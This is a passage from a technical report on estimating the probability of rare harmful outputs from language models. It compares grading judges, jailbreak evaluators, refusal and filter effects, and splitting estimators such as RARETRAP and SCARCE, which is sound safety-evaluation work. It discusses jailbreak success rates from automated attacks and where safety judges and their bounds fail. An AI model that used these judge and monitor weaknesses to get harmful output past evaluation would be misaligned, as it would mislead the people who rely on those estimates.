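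The table below applies the limit with p0 = 0.1. The last column gives the number of calls Walter's "at least" estimator would need for a 10% relative error at p = 10⁻⁵, if all survival ratios were equal and the conditional draws were exact.

| Scale and target | Values below the target | To pass, p must exceed | Calls for 10% error at p = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, target "yes" | 1 | 0.1 | 10,000,000 |
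| StrongREJECT, target 0.75 or more | 3 | 10⁻³ | 40,000 |
| XGUARD, target 4 | 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 26,000 |
| Bloom, target 7 or more | 6 | 10⁻⁶ | 18,000 |
| Grades 1 to 10, target 10 | 9 | 10⁻⁹ | 16,000 |

Failing the test rules out the standard "at least" algorithm with that p0, but not the repaired estimators. At p = 10⁻⁵, three of these scales fail, but on two of them a repaired estimator would still need hundreds of times fewer calls than crude Monte Carlo. Most of the saving comes from the first few grades. A single intermediate grade, which leaves two values below the target, would reduce the number of calls from ten million to about 126,000.

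But that grade has to be in the right place. If half of all outputs pass the first value and only one in 50,000 of those passes the second, the estimator needs about 7.5 million calls. The smallest survival ratio largely determines how many calls are needed, so a ten-point scale is little better than a yes-or-no verdict if nearly all the difficulty lies between two neighbouring grades.

Passing the test does not make rule (a) correct, as the original five-grade example showed with p0 = 0.1. Counting the survivors corrects the factors and leaves a squared relative error of about (1 − Δ)/(NΔ) per level, which is a relative error of about 6% when N = 1,000 and Δ = 0.2.

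The test also doesn't measure how easily a sampler can move between grades. On the XGUARD scale, grade 3 is explicit propaganda and grade 4 includes recruitment and attack planning. Grade 4 is more severe, but small changes to a piece of propaganda may seldom turn it into an attack plan. A Markov chain that edits grade 3 outputs might therefore rarely reach the higher grades, even if they make up a large share of outputs.

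### How language-model judges spread their grades

Many judges of harmful outputs return only yes or no. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges that researchers often use to decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Four of the judges return yes or no, and the other two, StrongREJECT and JADES, return a score between 0 and 1, to which the user applies a cut-off. JADES splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions, grades the answer to each on a five-level scale and combines the grades, so it can produce many different values.

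The finer scores did not reduce accuracy. JADES agreed with human labels most often, on 92.3% of one dataset and 95.2% of the other, and StrongREJECT came second on both. Mu attributes their performance to the structure of the grading procedure. Evaluators can therefore get intermediate levels for splitting without using a less accurate judge.

The model under test matters as much as the scale. Abishethvarman and colleagues put 3,840 prompts to six open models and measured how often each produced extremist content. The rate was 97.3% for Gemma and 3.2% for Llama 3, which mostly refused. If every unsuccessful prompt counts as grade 0, the survival ratio at that grade is 0.973 for Gemma and 0.032 for Llama 3. With p0 = 0.1, a run on Gemma would get past grade 0 easily, but one on Llama 3 would stall there. Gemma's and DeepSeek's responses were concentrated in grades 2 and 3, so any difficulty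 would come at a higher grade.

This makes rare-event estimation harder, because safety training moves probability into the lowest grade. Models whose harmful outputs are too rare to count are the most likely to have a very large atom at "refused".

Judges also leave parts of their scales unused. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested language models as graders of Thai bar exam essays, on a scale with half-point steps. All 15 scores that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to one set of answers were either 3.5 or 7.5. In a larger set of 150 scores, it also gave a few of 1.5 and 5.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so reading them would not have revealed how few grades it used.

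How tightly scores cluster varies between judges. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several models grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while two Qwen3 models gave scores concentrated near 10. A cluster of high scores does not harm splitting if it lies within the target event. But if the target were a score of 10 and most other outputs scored 9, there would be a large atom just below the target.

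None of these grades measure rare harm, and essays and proofs may call for different uses of a scale. Still, they show that an evaluator cannot infer the survival ratios from the printed scale and has to measure them for the judge and model being used.

A scale with more grades would help, but it can also make the judge agree less with human graders. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared grading scales on six benchmarks and found the closest agreement with human graders on a scale of 0 to 5 and the weakest on 0 to 10. If the target is a score of 5, the 0-to-5 scale has five values below the target, so it can pass the test only for p above 10⁻⁵.

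More grades may not reduce ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges score pairs of responses to the same prompt. When they took the most likely grade as the score, GPT-4o tied 17% of the pairs on a scale of 1 to 9 and 20% on a scale of 1 to 99. For Llama-3.1-8B, the larger scale reduced ties only from 35% to 24%.

Tie rates roughly indicate the size of the atoms. If two independent outputs tie with probability t, at least one score has probability t or more, because the chance of a tie is a weighted average of the scores' probabilities. A tie rate of 20% on a 99-point scale would therefore mean that at least a fifth of the outputs get the same grade. The pairs in this experiment were a better and a worse response, not independent draws from one model, so the figure is only a rough guide.

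### Expected grades from token probabilities

A language-model judge computes a probability for every possible grade before it prints one. An evaluator with access to those probabilities can use the expected grade, the average of the grades weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge gives grade 1 a probability of 0.9 for one response and 0.6 for another, with the rest on grade 2. The most likely grade is 1 for both, but the expected grades are 1.1 and 1.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that the expected grade preserves more of the difference between judgements than the most likely grade, which gives many different judgements the same score.

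The same approach turns a yes-or-no judge into a nearly continuous one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides the sum by the total for "yes" and "no" tokens. It describes the printed verdict as a one-bit version of this number, with many ties. The conclusion about yes-or-no judges therefore applies only to runs that use the printed verdict as the score. If the target event is "the probability of yes is at least 0.5", the run can use that probability to set its levels.

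Expected grades break ties, as random labels do, but they may also contain information about which output is closer to harm. Wang and colleagues found that, among pairs GPT-4o had tied on the nine-point scale, the expected grade matched the human preference in 72% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 69%.

That result concerns the general quality of responses, but splitting depends on telling which of two refusals is slightly closer to a harmful answer. If the judge's probabilities for refusals differ only because of wording or length, the expected grade guides splitting no better than a random label would.

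Letting the judge reason before it gives a grade makes the expected grade less useful. Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grade distribution, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.103 when it graded directly and 0.039 when it first wrote an explanation. The explanation mostly determines the grade, so the expected grade is close to a whole number. Small differences between scores near the same whole number prevent exact ties but may be mostly noise. Judges also scored more accurately without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons that used expected grades. However, these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and evaluators now often use reasoning models.

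Limited access to token probabilities can bring the atoms back. *Auditing the Judge* examines a commercial interface that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. For a plainly harmless output, "yes" may not be among them. If the evaluator records its probability as zero, all such outputs get the same score, so most harmless outputs could form a single atom.

*JudgeMoE* (2026) combines the outputs of several judges. Adding expected grades to printed ones raised its average rank correlation from 0.26 to 0.37. The paper recommends that benchmark reports state the range of the scale, how the score was extracted and whether it came from token probabilities. Reports on splitting with a judge should also give the survival ratio at each large atom, since two judges with the same printed scale can require very different numbers of calls.

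### Cut-offs before and after the levels

A cut-off causes no problem if it only defines the target event. The algorithm needs the full score below the target to set its levels, but after that it only has to check whether an output has reached the target. In Bloom, the judge returns a grade from 1 to 10, and the tool applies the cut-off at 7 only when it calculates the rate. A splitting run could use the ten grades as its score and "at least 7" as its target.

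Applying the cut-off before setting the levels would throw that information away. If the program converted each grade to "below 7" or "at least 7" before passing it on, the score would have a single atom below the target, with Δ = p. The target event and its probability would not change, but the number of calls needed for a 10% error at p = 10⁻⁵ could rise from 18,000 to ten million.

Merging neighbouring atoms multiplies their survival ratios, and this rule covers the intermediate cases. To compare their judge with human graders, Gupta and colleagues group grades 1 to 3 as low, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 10 as high. Suppose the survival ratios at grades 1, 2 and 3 were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. All three pass the test with p0 = 0.1. Merging them into "low" gives one atom with a ratio of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, which fails. Merging grades 7 to 10 changes nothing, because they are all in the target.

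A continuous score behaves the same way. If a program replaces every score below some value c with zero, this affects the method only when fewer than a share p0 of outputs score at least c, because it then erases differences that the first levels would have used.

An analyst can therefore often replace a thresholded score with a finer value that the program computed just before it. The verdict may come from a grade, the grade from token probabilities, and an overall score from several criteria that the program added up and rounded. Using these earlier values requires no extra calls to the model if the program saves them.

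### Refusals, missing scores, caps and rounding

Fixed scores for refusals are the most common cut-off of this kind. Mu describes how StrongREJECT first checks whether a response is a refusal. It gives refusals a score of zero and rates only the other responses for how specific and convincing they are. The survival ratio at zero is therefore at most the share of responses that are not refusals. If a model refuses 80% of the time, the first level with p0 = 0.1 can lie above the refusals. If it refuses 99.9% of the time, finding 100 responses that are not refusals takes about 100,000 calls, and the grades can help only after that.

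Service providers can add refusals of their own. Eshra and colleagues found that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of their randomly generated prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If every blocked prompt had the same lowest score, 27% of the prompts would score higher. That would stop a run with p0 = 0.5 but not one with p0 = 0.1.

Judges also sometimes refuse to score an output. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) asked two models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate the behaviour of an automated auditor in 893 transcripts. Opus 5 declined to rate 126 (14%), mostly ones that involved cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. The researchers averaged the two ratings, used a single rating where they had only one, and dropped transcripts that had none.

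The rule for missing scores can affect a rare-event estimate more than the choice of estimator, because judges may refuse to rate the outputs most likely to be harmful. Dropping those outputs changes the estimated quantity to the probability of harm among rated outputs. Scoring them zero enlarges the lowest atom and counts any harmful ones as harmless. Counting them as harmful places them in the target event, where ties cause no problems, but makes the estimate too high if some are harmless. Mu reduced the problem by using an uncensored model as the judge.

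A cap on high scores is harmless if it is at or above the target. Eshra and colleagues study responses of at least 20,000 tokens and stop generation at 20,003. In one of their runs, at least three-quarters of the new samples at the last level had exactly 20,003 tokens. This atom is very large, but it lies entirely inside the target event, so it does not affect the estimate. If an analyst later raised the target to 30,000 tokens without raising the cap, no response could reach the target. The atom at 20,003 would have a survival ratio of zero, and the run would stall or die out however common such long responses really were.

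Rounding creates atoms wherever many scores differ by less than the rounding step. Suppose a judge's probability of "yes" is below 0.005 for 99% of outputs. Rounded to two decimals, these all become 0.00, and a run with p0 = 0.1 stalls. Storing the logarithm of the probability to two decimals would keep 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ apart. The algorithm uses only the order of the samples, which taking logarithms of unrounded scores doesn't change, so the analyst can use whichever form loses least in rounding. Rounding can also change which outputs meet the target, since a cut-off of 0.50 applied after rounding admits outputs from 0.495 upwards.

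### Why discrete text alone does little harm

Text is discrete, so the distribution of any score computed from it has only atoms, even if the score is printed to ten decimals. This seldom matters by itself, because the error depends on how much probability falls on a single score value. If the tokens of a 100-token answer have a typical probability of 0.7, that exact answer has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. An atom will be large enough to notice only if the judge gives many different answers the same score.

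Suppose that, under rule (a), a level lands on an atom that holds a share m of the current population. With "at least" levels, the share of samples that pass is at least p0 and less than p0 + m, so recording p0 causes a relative error of less than m/p0. For m = 0.2% and p0 = 0.1, the error is below 2% per level. The random error per level is about 9.5% with N = 1,000, so atoms this small have a visible effect only in much larger runs.

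Response length is a score of this kind. In one of Eshra and colleagues' first populations, the middle half of the responses had between 238 and 514 tokens, so each length in that range accounted for about 0.2% of the responses on average. Their prompts are discrete too. The sampler moves through a continuous 200-dimensional space and converts each point into a 40-token prompt, so points that give the same prompt have the same score. They acknowledge that both kinds of tie can bias the estimate for each level and that their program doesn't correct for it. The bound suggests that the bias is small when the lengths are this spread out, but it could be large for a model that answers many prompts with the same short sentence.

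Discrete text can cause trouble by itself, mainly through stock refusals. If a model's standard refusal has 12 tokens and each has a probability of 0.998, the model produces it word for word about 98% of the time. If a judge always gives the same text the same score, its score distribution then has an atom of that size, even if it uses expected grades with no rounding. Only about 2% of outputs can score higher, so an "at least" run with p0 = 0.1 stalls there.

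## Splitting estimators published for language models

The first neural networks studied with splitting were image classifiers. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Webb and colleagues used it in 2019 to assess their robustness, with a Markov chain that moved through the space of possible images. The chain can take very small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. In text, the smallest step is to swap one token for another, which can change the whole response.

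Four splitting estimators for language models appeared between June and October 2026, and they deal with this problem in different ways. RARETRAP, by Eshra and colleagues, moves through a continuous space and converts each point into a prompt, but its score is still discrete. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge's verdict with a continuous number computed inside the judge. GA-AMLS, the method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, samples a model's internal activations from a continuous distribution and does not convert them back to text. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* keeps the text and the judge unchanged and splits responses while the model is still generating them.

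| Method | What is random | What sets the levels | How it records progress | Can ties distort the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARETRAP | The prompt | Response length or repetition | p0 per level, rule (a) | Yes |
| SCARCE | The query, from a mix of ordinary users and attackers | A projection of the judge's hidden state | p0 per level, rule (a) | In principle, but its score rarely ties |
| GA-AMLS | The activation, from a fitted distribution | The target token's lead over its closest rival | Counted shares, rule (b) | No |
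| Weighted ensemble | The tokens of the response | Groups of similar partial responses | Weights | No |

### Random prompts and very long responses

RARETRAP needs a distribution over prompts that a Markov chain can explore in small steps, so it builds each prompt from a vector of 200 independent standard normal numbers. A fixed random map turns the vector into 40 points in the embedding space of a surrogate model, where each token has its own position. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt. The surrogate can be the tested model itself or a small model such as Qwen3-0.6B. RARETRAP needs only the tested model's responses, so it also works on commercial models.

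The prompts come out as unreadable strings of characters from several scripts, so the estimates concern how models handle garbled input. The first target event is a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The second is a repetition score of at least 0.99, where the score is

1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

and Dₙ is the share of distinct sequences among all the n-token sequences in the response. Typical outputs in the tail are loops. One Qwen3.5-9B response kept announcing its final answer and then revising it until it reached the cap on length.

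Eshra and colleagues first try 200 prompts. If at least 20 reach the target, they report the share that did and stop. Otherwise they extend the population to N = 1,000 and run standard subset simulation with p0 = 0.1 and "at least" levels, recording 0.1 at each intermediate level. Of the 40 combinations of open model, surrogate and behaviour they tested, 16 needed only the first 200 prompts.

The table lists some of the estimates for long responses, all with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons.

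| Model | Target length | Intermediate levels (tokens) | Calls | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20,000 | none | 200 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20,000 | 7,070 | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10⁻² |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 20,000 | 3,706 | 1,900 | 1.3 × 10⁻² |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 20,000 | 637; 1,267 | 2,800 | 9.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Qwen3-14B | 20,000 | 330; 562 | 2,800 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 20,000 | 2,035; 3,652 | 2,800 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
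| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high) | 20,000 | 878; 1,719; 8,118 | 3,700 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (medium) | 6,000 | 492; 1,022; 2,243 | 3,700 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Most of these events are not very rare, which limits how many calls splitting can save. With 1,900 calls to GPT-5.4, crude Monte Carlo would find about 25 long responses and have a relative error of about 20%. Subset simulation would do no better, according to Beck and Zuev's approximation with their typical correlation between samples. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, the same approximation gives subset simulation a relative error of about 30%. Crude Monte Carlo would need around 34,000 calls to match that, nine times as many as subset simulation.

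The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. For Nemotron Nano, replacing Qwen3-0.6B with the model's own embeddings raises the estimate from 0.0093 to 0.545. Both estimates can be correct because each surrogate defines a different distribution of prompts, but models are comparable only under the same surrogate.

### How much ties could distort RARETRAP

RARETRAP uses rule (a) with a discrete score, the combination that can converge to the wrong number. Eshra and colleagues relate their score to the discrete problems of Chan and colleagues but leave handling ties to future work.

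For response length, the bias is probably small in most of their runs. In the first population for OLMo-3-7B with its own embeddings, a quarter of the responses had more than 159 tokens and a tenth had at least 479, which became the first level. The 15% in between covered 320 possible lengths, or about 0.05% per length on average. If the length chosen as the level has about that share of the responses, recording the probability as 0.1 gives a relative error of less than 0.5%, far below the random error. The same calculation gives a similar figure for the second level.

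The repetition score has an atom at zero, since a short response may not repeat any pair of tokens. At least a quarter of OLMo's first responses scored 0.000 to three decimals. The first level was 0.312, well above zero, so the atom caused no problem.

Copied samples add more ties. The program adjusts its step size so that the chain accepts about 30% of proposals and repeats the current sample in the other 70% or so of steps. A group of copies at the level usually contains only a few samples, so the relative change in the share of samples that pass is a few per cent.

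The problem is much clearer in a sensitivity test on Qwen3-14B with its own embeddings. Eshra and colleagues shortened the random vector from 200 numbers to 100, and the levels for response length were 275, 275, 312, 569 and 626 tokens before the run reached the target. A level of 275 can repeat only if about 900 of the 1,000 samples in the second population had exactly 275 tokens. All the samples passed the repeated level, but rule (a) assigns it a factor of 0.1, which alone makes the estimate ten times too low. In the matching run for repetition, the level failed to rise twice, at 0.19 and at 0.58, so the same error would make the estimate 100 times too low. The published table gives no estimate for either run.

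A likely cause is that many random vectors produced the same prompt. Halving the length of the vector halves the average squared distance of the points from the centre of the embedding space, so fewer tokens can be reached. The open models decode deterministically, so identical prompts give identical responses and scores. A Markov chain that rarely moved would produce the same pattern, and comparing the prompts would show which happened.

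No level repeated in the published runs with 200 numbers, but this rules out only the largest atoms. An atom holding 20% of the population could make the recorded factor up to three times too low while the levels kept rising as usual. Counting the samples that pass each level would reveal and correct such an error without extra calls to the model.

Eshra and colleagues also raised the target length and the cap for four combinations of model and surrogate. A response of at least 100,000 tokens also has at least 20,000, so the longer target cannot be more probable. Yet the estimate for Nemotron Nano rose from 0.0093 at 20,000 tokens to 0.015 at 100,000, and the estimate for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.0039 at 20,000 to 0.0076 at 32,768. If each pair of runs used the same random map, these differences are estimation error. Each is about two standard errors, so chance could explain them, but they suggest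 that a single run is reliable only to within a factor of about two.

### Checking RARETRAP against crude Monte Carlo

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with crude Monte Carlo in four configurations, two for length and two for repetition, with five RARETRAP runs in each. In all four, the average of the five runs fell inside the 95% confidence interval from crude Monte Carlo, as did most of the individual runs.

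The comparison is good evidence against large errors in those configurations. An estimate 12 times too low, as in the five-grade example, would have stood out, but smaller biases could have gone unnoticed. A run with two intermediate levels has a random error of roughly 25%, so an average of five runs is uncertain by about 10%, before allowing for the width of the Monte Carlo interval. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that the comparison covers.

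### Prompts that a safety filter blocked

The provider's filter blocked 73% of the random prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is too few to stall a run with p0 = 0.1 even if they all tied. The paper does not state what score a blocked prompt received. It reports that the blocked share fell to about 30% by the fourth level, which is hard to reconcile with a score of zero because every sample in the fourth population must score at least as high as the third level. Either the 30% includes prompts that the chain proposed but rejected, or some blocked responses kept a high token count.

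How the program handled the blocked prompts could affect the estimate more than ties do. If they scored zero, the estimate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ at medium effort applies to all prompts, and the rate among unblocked prompts is about 8.6 × 10⁻⁴. If the program instead discarded them and drew new ones, the estimate applies to unblocked prompts, and the rate over all prompts is about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

### A continuous score from inside the judge

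SCARCE avoids ties by setting its levels with a different score from the one that defines a jailbreak. A response counts as a jailbreak if Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, computes a probability above 0.8 that it is unsafe. To set the levels, Wang and colleagues use the classifier's hidden state, the numbers in its last layer before it produces a verdict. They average these over the response, compress the resulting 4,096 numbers to 64, and project those onto the single direction along which they vary most. Two different responses will almost never have the same projection, but responses that are identical word for word, such as stock refusals, could still give many samples the same score.

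The run estimates the probability of a substitute event A, that the projection is at least some value τ. To get from A to the true event T, that the response is a jailbreak, Wang and colleagues use two quantities from labelled data. Precision is the share of responses in A that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that are in A. The probability that a response is both in A and a jailbreak is P(A) × precision, and it is also P(T) × recall, so

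P(T) = P(A) × precision / recall

If one response in 10,000 is in A, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.25, then P(T) is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

Wang and colleagues assume a large group of users, a share η of whom are attackers. The attack data consist of about 40,000 records of automated, multi-turn attempts against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They multiply the share of attempts that succeed at a given turn, usually between 5% and 25%, by η to get a reference rate. For values of η from 0.001 to 0.1, the best version of SCARCE differed from the reference by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates are themselves uncertain by about 28%.

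An estimate can agree with a reference more closely than the reference is known, because the correction pulls the two together. Suppose that a labelled dataset has n responses, of which a are in A, b are jailbreaks and c are both. The corrected estimate is then

(a/n) × (c/a) / (c/b) = b/n

which is the share of jailbreaks in the dataset, whatever the score. If the correction and the reference come from the same corpus, as seems to be the case in the main experiment, an accurate estimate of P(A) has to reproduce the reference, even if the reference is wrong about attacks in general. So the 2.6% mainly measures how well the sampler estimated P(A).

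The way the score was chosen also makes a low error more likely. Wang and colleagues compared six families of scores, most of them with several values of τ, and reported the one closest to the reference rates. The second-closest had an average error of 2.8%, but the errors of the other four ranged from 17% to about 4,000%. One of these four had been among the best scores in their earlier experiment on handwritten digits. With that score, the estimate stayed at about 0.7 times the reference as N rose from 20,000 to 500,000, so a continuous score does not guarantee a consistent estimate of the probability of the event of interest.

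The correction also did not carry over to a second style of automated attack. With the precision and recall from the first style, SCARCE estimated 4.38 × 10⁻⁵ against a target of 7.60 × 10⁻⁵, which is 42% too low. After Wang and colleagues measured precision and recall again on the new attacks, the error was 2.9%. Taking more samples without remeasuring did not remove the error. At η = 10⁻⁴, the estimate with the old correction was still about 40% too low with 200,000 samples per level.

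Harmless queries can also inflate the estimate when attackers are rare. At η = 0.001 there are 999 harmless queries for every attack. If a harmless query is a thousandth as likely as an attack to land in A, harmless queries make up about half of A, and a correction that ignores them gives an estimate about twice the correct value. The precision therefore has to match the actual mix of users, and a labelled dataset with many attacks does not have that mix.

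Jailbreaks were rare in this experiment only because η was small. They were common enough among the attacks to count directly, so Wang and colleagues obtained the reference value without splitting, by multiplying the fraction of attacks that succeeded by η. The method would be more useful when attacks almost always fail, but labelled jailbreaks would then be scarce and the recall hard to measure.

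### A guarantee that ties do not violate

SCARCE has a proven bound on how far its estimate can exceed the true probability. The bound holds even when ties make the estimate far too low.

Let M be the estimate after some number of levels, divided by the true probability of passing those levels. M starts at 1, and at each level it is multiplied by the recorded factor and divided by the true share that passes. Wang and colleagues assume that the recorded factor is on average no larger than the true share, so the average of M never rises. Since M is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, by Ville's inequality. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is ever 20 or more times the true value, at whichever level the run stops.

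SCARCE records a factor of p0 at every level except the last, where it counts, so it assumes that at least a share p0 of outcomes passes each level. At levels defined by "at least", ties push the true share above p0, which satisfies the assumption. In the original five-grade example, the true shares at the first three levels are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, but rule (a) records 0.1 each time. M falls to 1/3, then 1/6, then 1/12, and the final estimate is 12 times too low without violating the guarantee. In a stall, every extra round divides M by ten, so the estimate heads towards zero while the guarantee still holds.

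SCARCE uses "at least" levels. With "strictly above" levels, ties have the opposite effect. The true shares in the same example are then 0.06 and 0.04, both below p0, so the assumption fails and the guarantee does not apply.

For a continuous score, the assumption fails slightly about half the time, when the level lands a little too high. With 20,000 samples per level and p0 = 0.1, the true share typically differs from p0 by only about 2% of p0, which hardly weakens a bound that already allows a factor of 20.

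The direction of the bound matters more for safety, because an evaluator who wants to show that a harmful output is rare needs an upper limit on its probability. The guarantee gives only a lower limit, although Wang and colleagues describe the reported probability as "a statistically valid upper bound". If the estimate is at most P/δ, then the true probability P is at least δ times the estimate. With δ = 0.05 and an estimate of 10⁻⁴, the guarantee implies that P is at least 5 × 10⁻⁶.

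### A continuous distribution in place of text

GA-AMLS goes further than SCARCE by replacing the distribution of inputs as well. Its target event is that a small model, given a random sequence of tokens, picks one particular token as the next one. The model makes this choice from its final activation, a list of 512 numbers, by computing a value called a logit for every token and taking the highest. GA-AMLS works only with that last step:

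1. Run random inputs through the model and collect the final activations.
2. Rescale the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Fit a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, to each coordinate separately.
4. Run splitting on activations drawn from the fitted distribution. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the target event is a score of at least 0.

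The fitted distribution is continuous and the score changes smoothly with the activation, so the score has no atoms. The algorithm counts the share of samples that passes each level, as in rule (b), so its factors would be correct even if there were ties. Its Markov chain uses the slope of the fitted density to propose moves towards typical activations and rejects any move whose score falls below the current level.

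Ties are therefore not a concern, but the estimate converges to the event's probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability under real inputs. The difference can be very large far into the tail. A standard normal variable exceeds 6 with probability about 10⁻⁹, while a Student-t variable with ten degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance, does so with probability about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. A modest amount of data from the middle of the distribution may not show which of the two is closer to the true distribution. Fitting each coordinate separately also leaves out any tendency of several coordinates to be extreme together, and some sampled activations may not correspond to any text.

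*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* tests GA-AMLS on models with one, two and four layers, using inputs from eight distributions. The reference probabilities come from Wu and Hilton's large sampling runs. The paper mainly compares GA-AMLS with Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition, which also works with activations. GA-AMLS had a lower squared error in the log probability for all three models. On a second measure, which treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, it was more accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied for the two-layer model.

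The ranking reversed under measures that penalize underestimates heavily. The competitor tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it avoids the largest penalties. GA-AMLS was closer to the reference on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Its worst underestimates were mostly for one input distribution. The paper attributes them to the tails of the fitted distribution and rules out poor mixing of the chain as the main cause, so longer runs would not remove them.

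Importance sampling over the input tokens often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest targets. Logarithmic error is infinite when the estimate is zero, so the paper introduces an error measure that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The same measure would suit splitting runs that end in extinction, which also give an estimate of zero.

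The reference values for the rarest tokens have a relative error of about 48%, which affects those tokens' scores and limits what the comparison can show about them. The estimators' errors vary from token to token by much more than that, so noise in the references does not explain the overall pattern. No test has yet shown whether the fitted distribution is good enough for a large model or for natural prompts.

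### Splitting a response while the model writes it

The weighted ensemble method, which comes from physical simulation, changes neither the distribution nor the event. The prompt is fixed and the randomness comes from the model's own choice of tokens. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* describes the following procedure:

1. Start N responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
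2. Let the model extend every response to the next checkpoint.
3. Sort the partial responses into groups, called bins, by how likely they seem to end in the target event.
4. Within each bin, draw a chosen number of responses to continue, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Divide the bin's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last checkpoint, finish the responses, and add up the weights of those that the judge places in the target event.

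Suppose that N = 1,000 and that ten partial responses, with a combined weight of 0.01, look promising at the first checkpoint. If each of the two bins gets 500 places, the ten promising responses become 500, each with a weight of 0.00002. If 1% of these become harmful and no others do, about five harmful responses appear, and the estimate is 5 × 0.00002 = 10⁻⁴. Crude Monte Carlo with 1,000 responses would usually find none.

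The procedure does not rely on a particular share of samples passing each level, so it has no recorded p0 that could be wrong. Resampling preserves the total weight of each bin, and the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. If half of all partial responses have the same score, they share a bin. The proof adapts to language models a weight argument that goes back to Kahn and Harris.

Unlike the other three methods, this one needs no Markov chain. The model continues a partial response by generating more tokens, which gives exact draws from the right distribution.

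Poor bins still make the estimate less precise. Its variance depends on how much the probability of ending in the target event differs between responses in the same bin. If most responses in a bin have almost no chance of reaching the event and a few have a much better chance, resampling can randomly discard those few. In the example, all 500 continuations descend from only ten partial responses, so they provide less information than 500 independent ones would. The estimate converges to the true probability as N grows if each bin keeps a fixed share of the places, but a single run can still return zero.

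The method can sort partial responses by a numerical score or by the model's internal representations, which after a few tokens may already contain signs of how a response will turn out. Using the representations requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely give. The judge only has to assess finished responses, so a yes-or-no judge is enough if another signal identifies the partial responses that are more likely to become harmful. The evaluator can also change the threshold that defines harm and reuse the same weighted responses, without running the model again.

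## When the judge is random or wrong

The repaired estimators handle ties correctly and converge to P(S ≥ q), where S is the score the judge returns. This probability is the share of prompts that lead to harm only if each prompt has one fixed score and that score reaches q exactly when the output is harmful. A continuous score that never ties can still fail either condition.

### Scores that change from one draw to the next

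Engineers usually define failure as the set of inputs x for which some function g(x) is zero or less. *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning* (2024) points out that this definition assumes g has a single value for each input. A wind turbine simulation violates this assumption because the same input parameters can produce infinitely many wind fields, each with its own turbine response.

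Language models also violate the assumption that the same prompt always gets the same score. A model that samples its tokens may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, and a judge that samples its verdict may grade the same answer differently the second time. The open models tested with RARETRAP avoid this because they decode deterministically, but Eshra and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the providers' default random sampling.

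When scores are random, some prompts pass a level by luck. Suppose that 5% of prompts pass the first level with every output, while the other 95% pass with one output in 20. Out of 1,000 prompts with one output each, about 50 pass reliably and about 48 pass by luck, so luck nearly doubles the number of survivors. If the program keeps only the prompts and scores a new output from each for the next population, about 45 of the 98 fall back below the level. In general, if prompt x passes with probability a(x), the share of survivors that pass again is the average of a(x)² divided by the average of a(x). This share is 1 only if each prompt either always passes or never passes.

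Rescoring breaks the product formula, which requires the probability that a score above one level is also above the next. In an extreme case, the score is uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt and the levels are preset at 0.9 and 0.99, so p = 0.01. One in ten of the stored scores above 0.9 is also above 0.99, which gives the correct estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. New scores are again uniform between 0 and 1, so only one in 100 is above 0.99, and the estimate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If the levels are instead set adaptively with p0 = 0.1, the second level is again near 0.9, and the run stalls even though no scores are tied.

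The estimate can also be too high. If the program scores each prompt again at every level and counts it as harmful whenever any score reaches the target, a prompt with a small harm rate r has about a 4r chance of being counted after four scorings.

### Storing the output and the verdict

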